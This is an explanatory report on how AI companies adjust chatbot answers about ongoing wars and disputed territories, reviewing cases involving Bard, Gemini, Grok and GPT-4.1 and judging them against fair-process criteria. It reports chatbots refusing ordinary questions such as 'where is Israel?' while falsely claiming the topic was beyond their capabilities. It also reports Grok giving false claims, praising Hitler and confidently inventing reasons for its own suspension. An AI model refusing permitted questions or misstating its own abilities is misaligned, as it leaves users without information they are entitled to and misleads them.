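# Who may change what AI says about ongoing wars and disputed territory, and by what process

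## How AI answers are changed after release, and what legitimacy means

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions about ongoing wars and about territory that more than one state claims. The companies behind them can change those answers after a model's release, sometimes within hours and often without telling anyone. An adjustment is a deliberate change that a company makes after release to how its model treats some class of question. A live conflict is a war or territorial dispute that has not ended, so its facts and the legal findings about it keep changing while people ask about it.

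The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call it their main source. The figures come from the institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), which is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. About a third of the people who get news this way ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. An instruction to a chatbot about which sources to trust can therefore also affect how they read the rest of the news.

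### One question, step by step

A user might ask an AI, "Is Crimea part of Russia?" Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014 and controls it, but Ukraine and much of the international community reject the annexation.

The operator places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question and can edit them at any time. The model processes the instructions and the question as a single text, so adding one line to the instructions can change the answer. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) contains an early demonstration with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Without added instructions, GPT-4 gave "Russia" when the researchers asked in Russian and "Ukraine" when they asked in Ukrainian. When they instructed it to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it gave "Ukraine" in both languages.

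The language of a question still affects newer models' answers, though less than it affected older models'. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 to 100, the ratings favoured Ukraine by 70 points in Ukrainian and by 45 in Russian.

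A system prompt can also affect answers about a war without mentioning the war. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). Much of what people know about a current war comes from the media, so such an instruction plausibly affects every answer about it.

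The next step is retrieval, in which the model searches for pages and bases its answer on them. ChatGPT does this either at the user's request or automatically, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*. An operator can favour some sites at this step and block others. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of sources affects answers, using Wikipedia passages on 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. On Crimea, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia when it had no documents but Ukraine when it had them. Most of the opinionated passages also favoured Ukraine.

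But controlling the sources does not fully control the answer. The same researchers asked GPT-4o in several languages about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, giving it the same neutral English passage each time. It used the passage to support Vietnam's claim when asked in Vietnamese and China's claim when asked in Chinese.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, reflect the text it learned from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows through six studies that governments' control of their media already influences model output through that text. A company can change the weights after release by fine-tuning, which is further training, for instance on sample questions paired with the answers it prefers. This makes answers like the samples more likely. Fine-tuning on questions about Crimea may also change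 answers about Kosovo and Kashmir, because the same weights produce them all.

The difference between retrieval and weights matters most when a company wants to remove something. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, illustrates this with the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. An operator can block those sites at the retrieval step, but DFRLab argues that once their text is in the weights, only a full and very expensive retraining can remove it. DFRLab is probably right about removal, but fine-tuning can still make a model less likely to repeat what it learned from the sites.

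The last method is a filter, a separate check that blocks or replaces a question or an answer. Google, for example, disables AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for some breaking news. In the Reuters Institute's example, UK searches about the latest events in the Iran war brought up news articles and no AI summary, while searches about the war's background did bring one up. This kind of filter doesn't change what the model would say about the war, only whether users see it.

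### Replacing the model, or splitting it by country

Two other means change several of these steps at once. One is to replace the whole model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually exact timetable for one replacement that went wrong, though the problem had nothing to do with war. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April as a quick remedy and began restoring the old model the next day. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows such changes on his blog, quotes the company's admission that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

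A company can also run different versions of its AI in different countries, which the industry calls localization. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the aim as speaking local languages, respecting local laws and reflecting local norms and values. This is harmless for most topics, but Russian law treats Crimea as part of Russia and Ukrainian law treats it as part of Ukraine, so respecting local law would mean giving conflicting answers in the two countries.

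The timings and ratings below are rough, and apart from the OpenAI episode they follow from how each means works.

| Means | Speed | Precision | Visibility to outsiders | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minutes to hours | Low to medium; the text precedes every conversation | Good if the company publishes the prompt, otherwise poor | Easy: restore the old text |
| Preferred or barred sources | Hours | Medium; works on sites, not on single claims | Citations show what the model used, not what the operator barred | Easy |
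| Filter | Hours | Coarse; often catches harmless questions | A refusal is visible, the rule behind it is not | Easy |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Can target a topic, with side effects elsewhere | Poor; outsiders can only test the answers | Requires the earlier weights or more training |
| Replacement of the model | Months to build, days to roll out | Very low; everything may shift | A new name or date at most, unless release notes give more | Quick if the old model is still available |
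| Different version by country | Depends on the means underneath | By place, not by question | Poor; each user sees one version | Depends on the means underneath |

The fastest ways to change a model's answers are also the easiest to undo, which suits both a company under pressure and whoever is applying the pressure. Visibility is less straightforward than the table suggests, because people can see a real change in a model's instructions and still blame it for the wrong thing. When outsiders obtained ChatGPT's prompts from before and after the April fix, people suspected that a line about matching the user's "vibe" had caused the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that it had not. Willison (2025) noted this in an update and wished that OpenAI would publish its system prompts as Anthropic does.

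### Events, legal status and judgement

An answer about a disputed place usually contains several kinds of statement. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) analyses a 2023 reply in which ChatGPT described Crimea as "part of Ukraine, although it is currently controlled by Russia". The claim about Russian control concerns events, as do claims about who struck what and how many people died. Evidence can in principle settle these. The claim that Crimea is part of Ukraine concerns legal status. Words like "occupied", "annexed" and "genocide" also make legal claims, and someone has to decide how the legal rule applies to the events. A user may also ask whether Russia was justified or whether sanctions are fair. Those questions call for political or moral judgement, and no investigator or court can settle them.

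Control of a territory is easily confused with legal sovereignty over it. In *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, the engineer Dobrovolsky describes how this happens in software. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for an interactive map of Europe, and all three showed Crimea as part of Russia. He traced the result to Natural Earth, a free map database that many programming packages copy. Natural Earth's policy is to show de facto control, but its entry for Crimea records "Russia" in a field for sovereignty. Every map that uses the file therefore turns a fact about who controls Crimea into a legal claim, even if nobody intended to make one.

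People who test chatbots mix the layers too. An audit in the Kyiv Independent tested six models on seven "well-documented facts" about the war. These included who committed the atrocities in Bucha, which is a question about events, and whether Ukraine committed "genocide" in Donbas, which also needs a legal definition. Another was who started the war. That has a plain answer if it means which army crossed the border in February 2022, but the two sides have argued ever since over who is ultimately to blame. Chupilkin warns that the labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" describe which side an argument favours, not whether it is factually correct. A company that moved its model towards the middle of such a scale would be compromising on questions of fact.

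During an ongoing conflict, every layer keeps changing. Early reports come largely from the parties, whose accounts may never overlap. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare coverage of Crimea with the country labels removed. Russian outlets presented 96–97% support for "reunification" in the referendum on joining Russia and emphasized turnout and procedure. They gave the Crimean leader Sergey Aksyonov his official title, while Ukrainian outlets called him the head of a "puppet government". The two sides hardly contradicted each other on the peninsula's water supply, because Russian outlets covered the shortage after the North Crimean Canal closed and Ukrainian outlets covered infrastructure on the mainland. Each account could be accurate but incomplete.

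Those events are old, but for a strike that happened last night there may be nothing to retrieve except two such accounts, and an investigation that reports months later can overturn both. Legal status takes even longer to settle, since courts take years and an occupation can begin or end when the front line moves. Moral judgements depend on both the facts and the legal status, so they change too. A company will therefore often have a good reason to change what its model tells people about a war, but a company doing a government a favour would also say that the facts had changed.

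### Acceptance, justification and procedure

Someone who objects to a change in an AI's answer may think the new answer is wrong, or that the company had no right to change it. The second complaint is about legitimacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when its power is justified.

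Acceptance is weak evidence of legitimacy when the power in question is hard to see, as it can be with chatbots. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A company might read the higher figure as a form of acceptance, but a secret change can leave trust untouched because people cannot accept or reject an adjustment they have never heard of.

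Justified authority is the more demanding sense, and philosophers developed it mainly for states, which, unlike chatbots, can force people to obey. The closest fit is probably Joseph Raz's account, in which an authority is justified if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgment. A user who accepts a chatbot's answer about Crimea instead of reading the sources is relying on it in roughly this way. Critics object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such accounts confuse knowing best with having the right to decide. This objection has some force for chatbots too, since OpenAI may know more than anyone about its model's errors and still have no standing to decide which country Crimea belongs to.

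Legitimacy also differs from correctness. Procedural legitimacy is the standing a decision has because of how it was made, even among people who dislike the result. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, gives the example of a person who disagrees with a "not guilty" verdict but accepts it as legitimate because the trial was fair. Conversely, if a company's owner ordered a change on a whim and the new answer happened to be accurate, users would still have no reason to trust the next one.

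### Four conditions from health-care rationing

The best-known test of a fair decision process comes from health care. Every health system has to refuse some treatments that would help someone. Several countries first set up commissions to write principles for these decisions, but the principles proved too general to decide actual cases. People will always disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, and someone still has to decide whether to provide a drug. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, concluded that people who disagree about principles may still agree on a fair process.

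Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set out four conditions. The first, publicity, requires the process to be fully open about the grounds for its decisions. Second, decisions must rest on reasons that stakeholders can agree are relevant. Third, decisions must be open to revision in light of new evidence and arguments, and Daniels adds that the people affected need a way to appeal. Fourth, something must enforce the other three conditions. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains that this can be voluntary or public regulation.

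Under these conditions, a company would have to publish its rule for answering questions about Crimea and the reason for that rule. A finding by an international body could count as a relevant reason, but a wish to keep access to a market could not. A Crimean resident or a Ukrainian official would need somewhere to contest the wording, and someone would have to make sure that the company met these conditions even when they became inconvenient.

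One advantage of this test is that people don't have to agree on principles in advance. Daniels expects the reasons to develop as decision-makers face real cases, which suits a war that may raise legal questions nobody has thought of yet. The test also applies to decisions made under time pressure. *SARS and hospital priority setting* used the four conditions to evaluate a hospital's choices during an epidemic. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Daniels holds that what matters is whether the people a decision disadvantages can accept the moral authority of whoever made it.

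A fair process does not make every result acceptable. Daniels and Sabin accept that wider considerations of justice limit what it may decide; for example, decisions must not discriminate. Answers about a war must also match what happened. Consultation cannot legitimate a false statement about who shelled a hospital, but the legitimacy of an answer about who is to blame may depend almost entirely on the procedure.

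The analogy with health care is weakest in its assumptions about the participants. Daniels assumes "fair minded" people who look for terms they can justify to each other and who share the goal of meeting a population's health needs. Two states at war share no such goal, and one may use an appeals procedure against the other by flooding it with complaints or forged evidence. No process should therefore be required to win the consent of both states. A more realistic standard is whether users who want to know what happened, including those who sympathize with either side, could accept the reasons as relevant.

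Jurisdiction is the other weak point. The systems that Daniels and Sabin list as using their framework, among them those of Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom, each serve a defined group of people and are accountable to some authority. A Californian company that answers questions from Kyiv, Moscow and Delhi has no equivalent public or authority, and this weakens enforcement the most of the four conditions. The company's task is easier than a hospital's in one respect. A hospital can give a bed to only one patient, but the company's AI can report who controls Crimea, what international bodies have found and what each side claims, and leave the judgement to the reader.

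## What companies have changed: the documented cases

Most public evidence of changes concerns two companies, Google and xAI, and one conflict, between Israel and the Palestinians. The evidence varies in quality. xAI has admitted some of its changes, and outsiders have read the edited instructions. In other cases, the evidence is little more than a few odd answers that users or reporters copied down. These may not reflect a change by the company, because a model can give different answers to the same question on the same day.

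### Google's refusals on Israel and Palestine

In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, users noticed that Google's chatbot Bard would not answer questions about Israel or Palestine. VentureBeat found that the block covered even "where is Israel?". Sportskeeda's *Why are answers to questions about Hamas and Israel not available* quotes Bard's stock reply: "I'm a text-based AI, and that is outside of my capabilities." This was untrue, since Bard was giving VentureBeat fairly extensive summaries of the Russia-Ukraine war at the time.

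The refusals are well documented, but their cause is inferred. A model that can summarize the war in Ukraine can also answer where Israel is, so Google had probably installed a filter that reacted to the words "Israel" and "Palestine". VentureBeat asked Google about the refusals but had no reply when it published, so it's unknown who approved the block or how long Google meant it to last. How Bard answered before the block is also partly assumed, because the reports don't quote any of its earlier answers.

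Peli Greitzer, the literary theorist who discovered the block, called it "probably better than the alternative". VentureBeat took the alternative to be something like ChatGPT's answers when users asked whether Israelis and Palestinians deserve justice. Asked about Israelis, ChatGPT replied that justice is a fundamental principle for everyone, but asked about Palestinians, it began by calling the question complex and highly debated. Nobody has shown that OpenAI adjusted either answer, and the difference could come from the model's training text.

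Google renamed Bard to Gemini in early 2024, and the refusals became one-sided. 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reports that Gemini would not answer "where is Palestine?" or "where is Gaza?" and sent the user to Google Search, but it answered "where is Israel?" and "where is Tel Aviv?". ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both answered the question about Palestine, although Copilot also showed a map of Palestine, Texas.

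Google did not immediately respond to 404 Media either, so the cause is again unknown. Google may have narrowed the Bard block by taking "Israel" off a list of words and leaving "Palestine" and "Gaza" on it, or a filter for war news may have caught words that appear mostly in such news. Either could have happened without Google intending to favour Israel, but users could see only that Gemini would locate one side's territory and not the other's.

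At about the same time, Google did announce a restriction on election questions. It said in a blog post that it would limit Gemini's answers to them, starting with the United States and India. Field, in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*, quotes Google's reason, "an abundance of caution on such an important topic", which would also have suited a restriction on questions about Gaza.

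Gemini no longer refuses all questions about Israel and the Palestinians. In June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative American advocacy group, asked it whether Jerusalem is Israel's capital simply because Israel says so. Gemini called the matter debated, then said the claim is "largely not recognized by the international community", which the group took as proof of left-wing bias. In *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, Attia (2026) was also able to test Gemini and ChatGPT on matched pairs of prompts about Israelis and Palestinians.

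Gemini also answers questions about the 2026 war in Iran, but its answers differ by language. Jewish Insider describes a test in which Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties in English, but described only hypothetical future conflicts in Persian. Nothing suggests that Google introduced this difference on purpose. Some refusals also persist. The blog post *Diplomacy as Alibi* reports that Gemini's Deep Research tool declined to write about whether negotiations were a pretext for war, but this is one user's experience.

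None of these reports mentions Google announcing that it had lifted the block. Google therefore seems to have imposed and removed a restriction concerning a live conflict without publicly recording either step.

### Grok's two unauthorized edits

Grok answers many of its users publicly on X, a social network that Musk owns along with xAI. The first two Grok cases do not involve a war, but they show how easily a chatbot's answers can be changed.

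In February 2025 users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had previously told some users that Musk "spreads lies". While the line was in place, Grok would not use sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. xAI then removed the line. When Nolan asked Grok about Musk, it answered that he "amplifies disinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

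xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed both the instruction and its removal. He added that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk "was not involved at any point", but those claims rest on xAI's word alone. Babuschkin also took the episode as a sign that "the system is working as it should", which is partly right. Outsiders caught the line because they could read the prompt, but a single employee had been able to decide which sources Grok could use about a sitting president, and could as easily have told it to ignore sources that accuse a particular army of war crimes.

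A similar incident three months later had a worse result. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics, which Grok supplied before bringing up attacks on white farmers. xAI said someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 that morning so that Grok would "provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorized and did not name the person responsible.

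According to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025), the edit circumvented xAI's normal review process. So xAI had a review process by May, at least on paper. IT-Online reports that the company's corrective measures included publishing its prompts.

People noticed this edit quickly because it affected even answers about baseball. A more careful edit would have changed only answers to questions about South Africa, and it might have lasted much longer.

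### The prompt changes of July 2025

Musk had been complaining publicly about Grok's answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns. This strongly suggests that his complaint led to the change, although without his promise, one answer before and one after would be thin evidence.

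Grok's system prompt changed over the same months. The May version, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media, which is milder than July's instruction about media bias. Another July line told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided that it had good evidence for them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, and later apologized. A week later xAI restored the permission to make such claims.

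The New York Times tested the effect of these edits by giving Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Michigan Public's report, which comes from NPR, states that right-wing violence has been more frequent and deadlier, so the July answer was false.

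By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses did not have these instructions, and its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This is the best before-and-after measurement of a company's adjustments so far. The reporters could replay old prompts instead of relying on users' screenshots, and they used the business version as a comparison. But the questions come from a survey of political ideology, so the test shows how prompts work but provides little evidence about Gaza or Ukraine. The answers that moved left also suggest that a short instruction is a poor way to steer answers, even for someone who knows what result they want.

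### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions on Israel

xAI released Grok 4 that same week. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the "Israel vs Palestine conflict". Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, retrieved 19 posts and 10 web pages, and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it produced a long table of arguments for both sides despite the one-word limit.

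Willison found no instruction from xAI telling Grok to follow Musk's views. The system prompt asked for sources that represent all parties, and Grok readily repeated its instructions when asked. Willison guessed that the model connected a question about "you" with xAI, and xAI with Musk, and he thought the behaviour was probably unintended. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

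xAI soon gave much the same explanation as Willison. It stated in the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself. It also added a line that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

So the searches for Musk's views were probably accidental, and the documented change is the correction that followed. This is the only case here in which a company published both the wording of a change that bears on a war and a reason for it that supporters of either side could accept. These reports include no systematic retest, so it's unclear how well the new line worked.

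### The suspension of August 2025

On 11 August 2025 X briefly suspended Grok's account. Visitors saw the standard notice for accounts that break X's rules, according to Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025). Grok had been telling users that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, citing the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem. Both governments deny the charge. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) dates Grok's first such answers to March.

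After the account returned, Grok gave a more guarded answer, quoted in Daily Sabah's *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post*. The answer mentioned that the court had noted a "plausible" risk and that Israel claimed self-defence, and concluded, "War crimes likely, but not proven genocide."

The evidence doesn't establish that X suspended Grok over its first answer or that xAI then replaced that answer. Grok's explanations of the suspension contradicted each other. Some replies attributed it to an automated flag under X's hate speech rules, and others to a "platform glitch". BOOM quotes a reply attributing it to "pro-Israel users", and the Taipei Times (2025) reports another accusing Musk of "censoring me".

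A chatbot doesn't know about X's moderation decisions unless someone supplies that information, so Grok's replies about its suspension are not evidence of the cause, however confident they sound. Musk also wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He called the suspension "just a dumb error" but did not say what the error was, and the South China Morning Post's *Musk’s Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza ‘genocide’ claims* notes that no official explanation followed. Musk was in a better position than anyone to find out, but he also had an obvious interest in playing the matter down.

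It is just as uncertain whether anyone deliberately changed Grok's answer. Grok continued to defend the genocide claim after the account came back, replying in one case that "facts substantiate the claim". Because the old and new answers overlapped in time, chance or differences in how users worded the question could explain the change at least as well as a deliberate edit. Two months earlier, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had already documented inaccurate and inconsistent answers from Grok about the fighting between Israel and Iran.

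The later answer was also closer to the court's position, since the judges had not ruled on whether Israel was committing genocide. If xAI did edit the answer, the change may have made this part more accurate, and the complaint would be that xAI made it secretly.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and the record for 2026

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for changes systematically. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counts how often they refuse. Because the pages stay the same, a jump in refusals must come from a change at the company or from chance.

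Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate when asked to repeat pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change. Refusal rates on related topics stayed fairly stable, as did those of the newly released GPT-5. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over Gaza, or testing a new policy on one model.

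The researchers collected at most ten pages for each topic, so the large percentage jump probably amounts to only about four pages. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent model in the study. When its refusals on abortion rose a week later, the researchers ran one of the pages another 100 times, and GPT-4.1 refused or evaded the request every time, which makes the abortion change convincing. They describe no such check for Israel, so an adjustment there is plausible but unproven.

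They also tested the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused about 31% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China. It often returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of text, and its refusals barely varied from one round to the next. This looks like a filter with a fixed rule, and therefore a standing restriction rather than an adjustment. Dai and colleagues compare DeepSeek's replies about Taiwan from February and April 2025, but the company released a new version of its model in between, which may explain any difference.

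Few cases are documented for 2026, even though many people now ask chatbots about wars. The clearest wartime restriction by a company is Google's withholding of AI Overviews for the latest news from Iran, described earlier. On 28 February, the first day of that war, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, and many users were asking it to check claims. RTÉ found that Grok was creating and spreading misinformation about the war. Those were errors, and there is no evidence that xAI adjusted the answers in either direction.

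Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison from 2026 that points to a deliberate change in what AI says about Ukraine, Venezuela or Taiwan. A better-documented change that year came from the US government. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot stopped commenting on past elections soon after contradicting President Trump.

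### How the cases score

The table scores each case against Daniels and Sabin's four conditions. The scores are judgements. Where nobody knows whether a company made a change, the scores describe how it handled the episode.

| Case | Publicity | Relevant reasons | Appeal and revision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard block, October 2023 | No | None given | No known route | None known |
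| Gemini on Palestine, 2024 | No | None given | No known route | None known |
| Grok on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Partly: users could read the line, but xAI explained it only after they complained | No: it shielded the owner and a president | Partly: xAI reversed it after complaints on X | Failed: nobody checked the edit |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Partly: xAI explained it afterwards | No: xAI itself disowned the change | Partly: quick reversal, no formal route | Failed: the edit bypassed review |
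| Grok prompt changes, July 2025 | Partly: the text was readable, the grounds were mostly Musk's posts | Weak: distrust of the media is not evidence about any particular claim | Partly: xAI removed one line after an outcry, then restored it | None known beyond xAI |
| Grok 4 correction, July 2025 | Yes: wording and reason | Yes: the owner's opinions should not decide the answer | Partly: outsiders' tests led to it | None known beyond xAI |
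| Grok on Gaza, August 2025 (cause unknown) | No | No: "dumb error" explains nothing | No known route | None known |
| GPT-4.1 on Israel, August 2025 (unproven) | No | None given | No known route | None known |

Enforcement was the weakest part of the process in these cases, since no outside body reviewed a decision under a rule that the company had to follow. Appeals fared slightly better, because xAI did respond to public embarrassment. The closest officials came to a successful appeal was over elections, when X changed Grok in August 2024 after several US states complained in a public letter (Fortune, 2024). A resident of Gaza or Donetsk probably couldn't get a company's attention this way.

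Five of the eight cases concern xAI, but this doesn't show that xAI adjusts its model more than other companies do. Grok posts its answers where millions of people can see them, xAI's owner announces some changes in advance, and outsiders can read Grok's prompts. xAI therefore has both the best score in the table and some of the worst. The three cases from Google and OpenAI are all refusals, which are the easiest kind of change to notice from outside. In none of them did either company replace one full answer about a war with another. The companies may never do this, or they may do it well enough that outsiders don't notice.

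Undocumented cases will be hard to recover. Researchers usually can't find out what a chatbot told people last year, because the answers change often and nobody keeps them (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The New York Times could reconstruct Grok's past behaviour only because the old prompts were still available. If a company changed its model's answers about Ukraine by fine-tuning in 2024 and has since retired that model, outsiders can no longer test it.

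## The view that companies may decide if they publish their rules

In most of the documented cases, a company changed its AI's answers without citing any rule it had published beforehand. One response is that the companies had the right to make these decisions but were wrong to make them secretly. On this view, OpenAI or Google may decide how its model answers questions about Crimea or Gaza, as long as it publishes its rules and follows them.

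The closest comparison is a newspaper, where an editor decides whether to write "occupied" or "disputed", often in a style guide, and answers for the choice to readers, owners and sometimes a court. Readers who dislike the choice can buy another paper. Few people would want a government ministry to approve the style guide, and defenders of company authority see no reason to treat a chatbot differently.

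This argument depends on competition, as does OpenAI's policy toward developers, the businesses that build products on its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives developers a lot of freedom on the grounds that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, since someone who distrusts ChatGPT's answers about Gaza can switch to Claude or Gemini.

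Companies can also correct a chatbot quickly. OpenAI started correcting the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in only about two days. If a chatbot is repeating a forged report about last night's air strike, someone has to correct it today, and no court or international body works that fast.

Published rules are supposed to stop the company from abusing this freedom. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such rules let outsiders see whether a company intended an answer and whether its model met the company's own standard. He thought even quite bad rules would have these benefits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

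*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the flattering version of GPT-4o as a failure to follow them, because OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited such flattery. Critics could therefore judge OpenAI by its own rules. They could not do the same with Google over Bard's refusals to answer questions about Israel without a published rule to compare the refusals with.

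### The chain of command

OpenAI first released the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the current version, dated 29 October 2026, which groups the rules under five values, including honesty and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with its predecessor. He found that OpenAI's most basic commitments, its "red-line principles", had not changed and that the Spec as a whole was similar in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 text is therefore still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, though some sentences may have changed since.

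The Spec centers on a "chain of command" that ranks instructions in five levels. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The Crimea examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from OpenAI.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Possible effect on a question about Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec; nobody can override it | The model refuses to help plan an attack on the peninsula |
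| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in standing messages | One country's version follows a special rule |
| Developer | A business that builds on the model | A news app has the model answer from Kyiv's point of view |
| User | The person asking; OpenAI also sets defaults here | The answer is objective unless the user asks for Russia's best case |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default that context can override | The model is willing to discuss the subject |

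A Ukrainian or Russian business can therefore build a one-sided chatbot on OpenAI's models without breaking the chain of command. In a parallel example in the Spec, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges there that the user may not know about the instruction. It encourages but does not require developers to follow its consumer commitments. It also points out that anyone can use ChatGPT instead, but that option helps only people who suspect something is wrong with the app they already have.

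### Objectivity, refusals and false neutrality

The rule most relevant to wars is "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. On moral questions, it should generally supply context, such as laws and cultural perspectives, without taking a side. Where people hold several significant views, it should present the strongest arguments for each and give the views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It should also avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing someone.

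Under this rule, ChatGPT would state plainly that Russia controls Crimea. It would describe each country's legal claim and give more space to Ukraine's, which has far more international support. If a user asked whether the annexation was justified, it would present the arguments and let the user decide.

Objectivity is a user-level default, so only an explicit request can override it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the current Model Spec keeps this stronger protection, and the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. A question in Russian is not a request for the Russian government's view, so OpenAI should want to remove the gap Chupilkin measured between answers in Russian and Ukrainian, at least in its own model.

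Under OpenAI's limits on neutrality, the model should also state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. Where no valid opposing perspective exists, it should answer directly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". On a natural reading, the model should therefore treat who killed civilians in Bucha as a question of fact, despite Russia's denials. The rule on genocide gives less help with Gaza, because people disagree about whether Israel is committing genocide, and hardly anyone in that argument defends genocide itself.

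Another rule, "No topic is off limits", concerns refusals. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and it lists "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" as a bad answer. Bard gave nearly the same answer to people who asked about Israel and Palestine, so Google's block would have broken OpenAI's rule.

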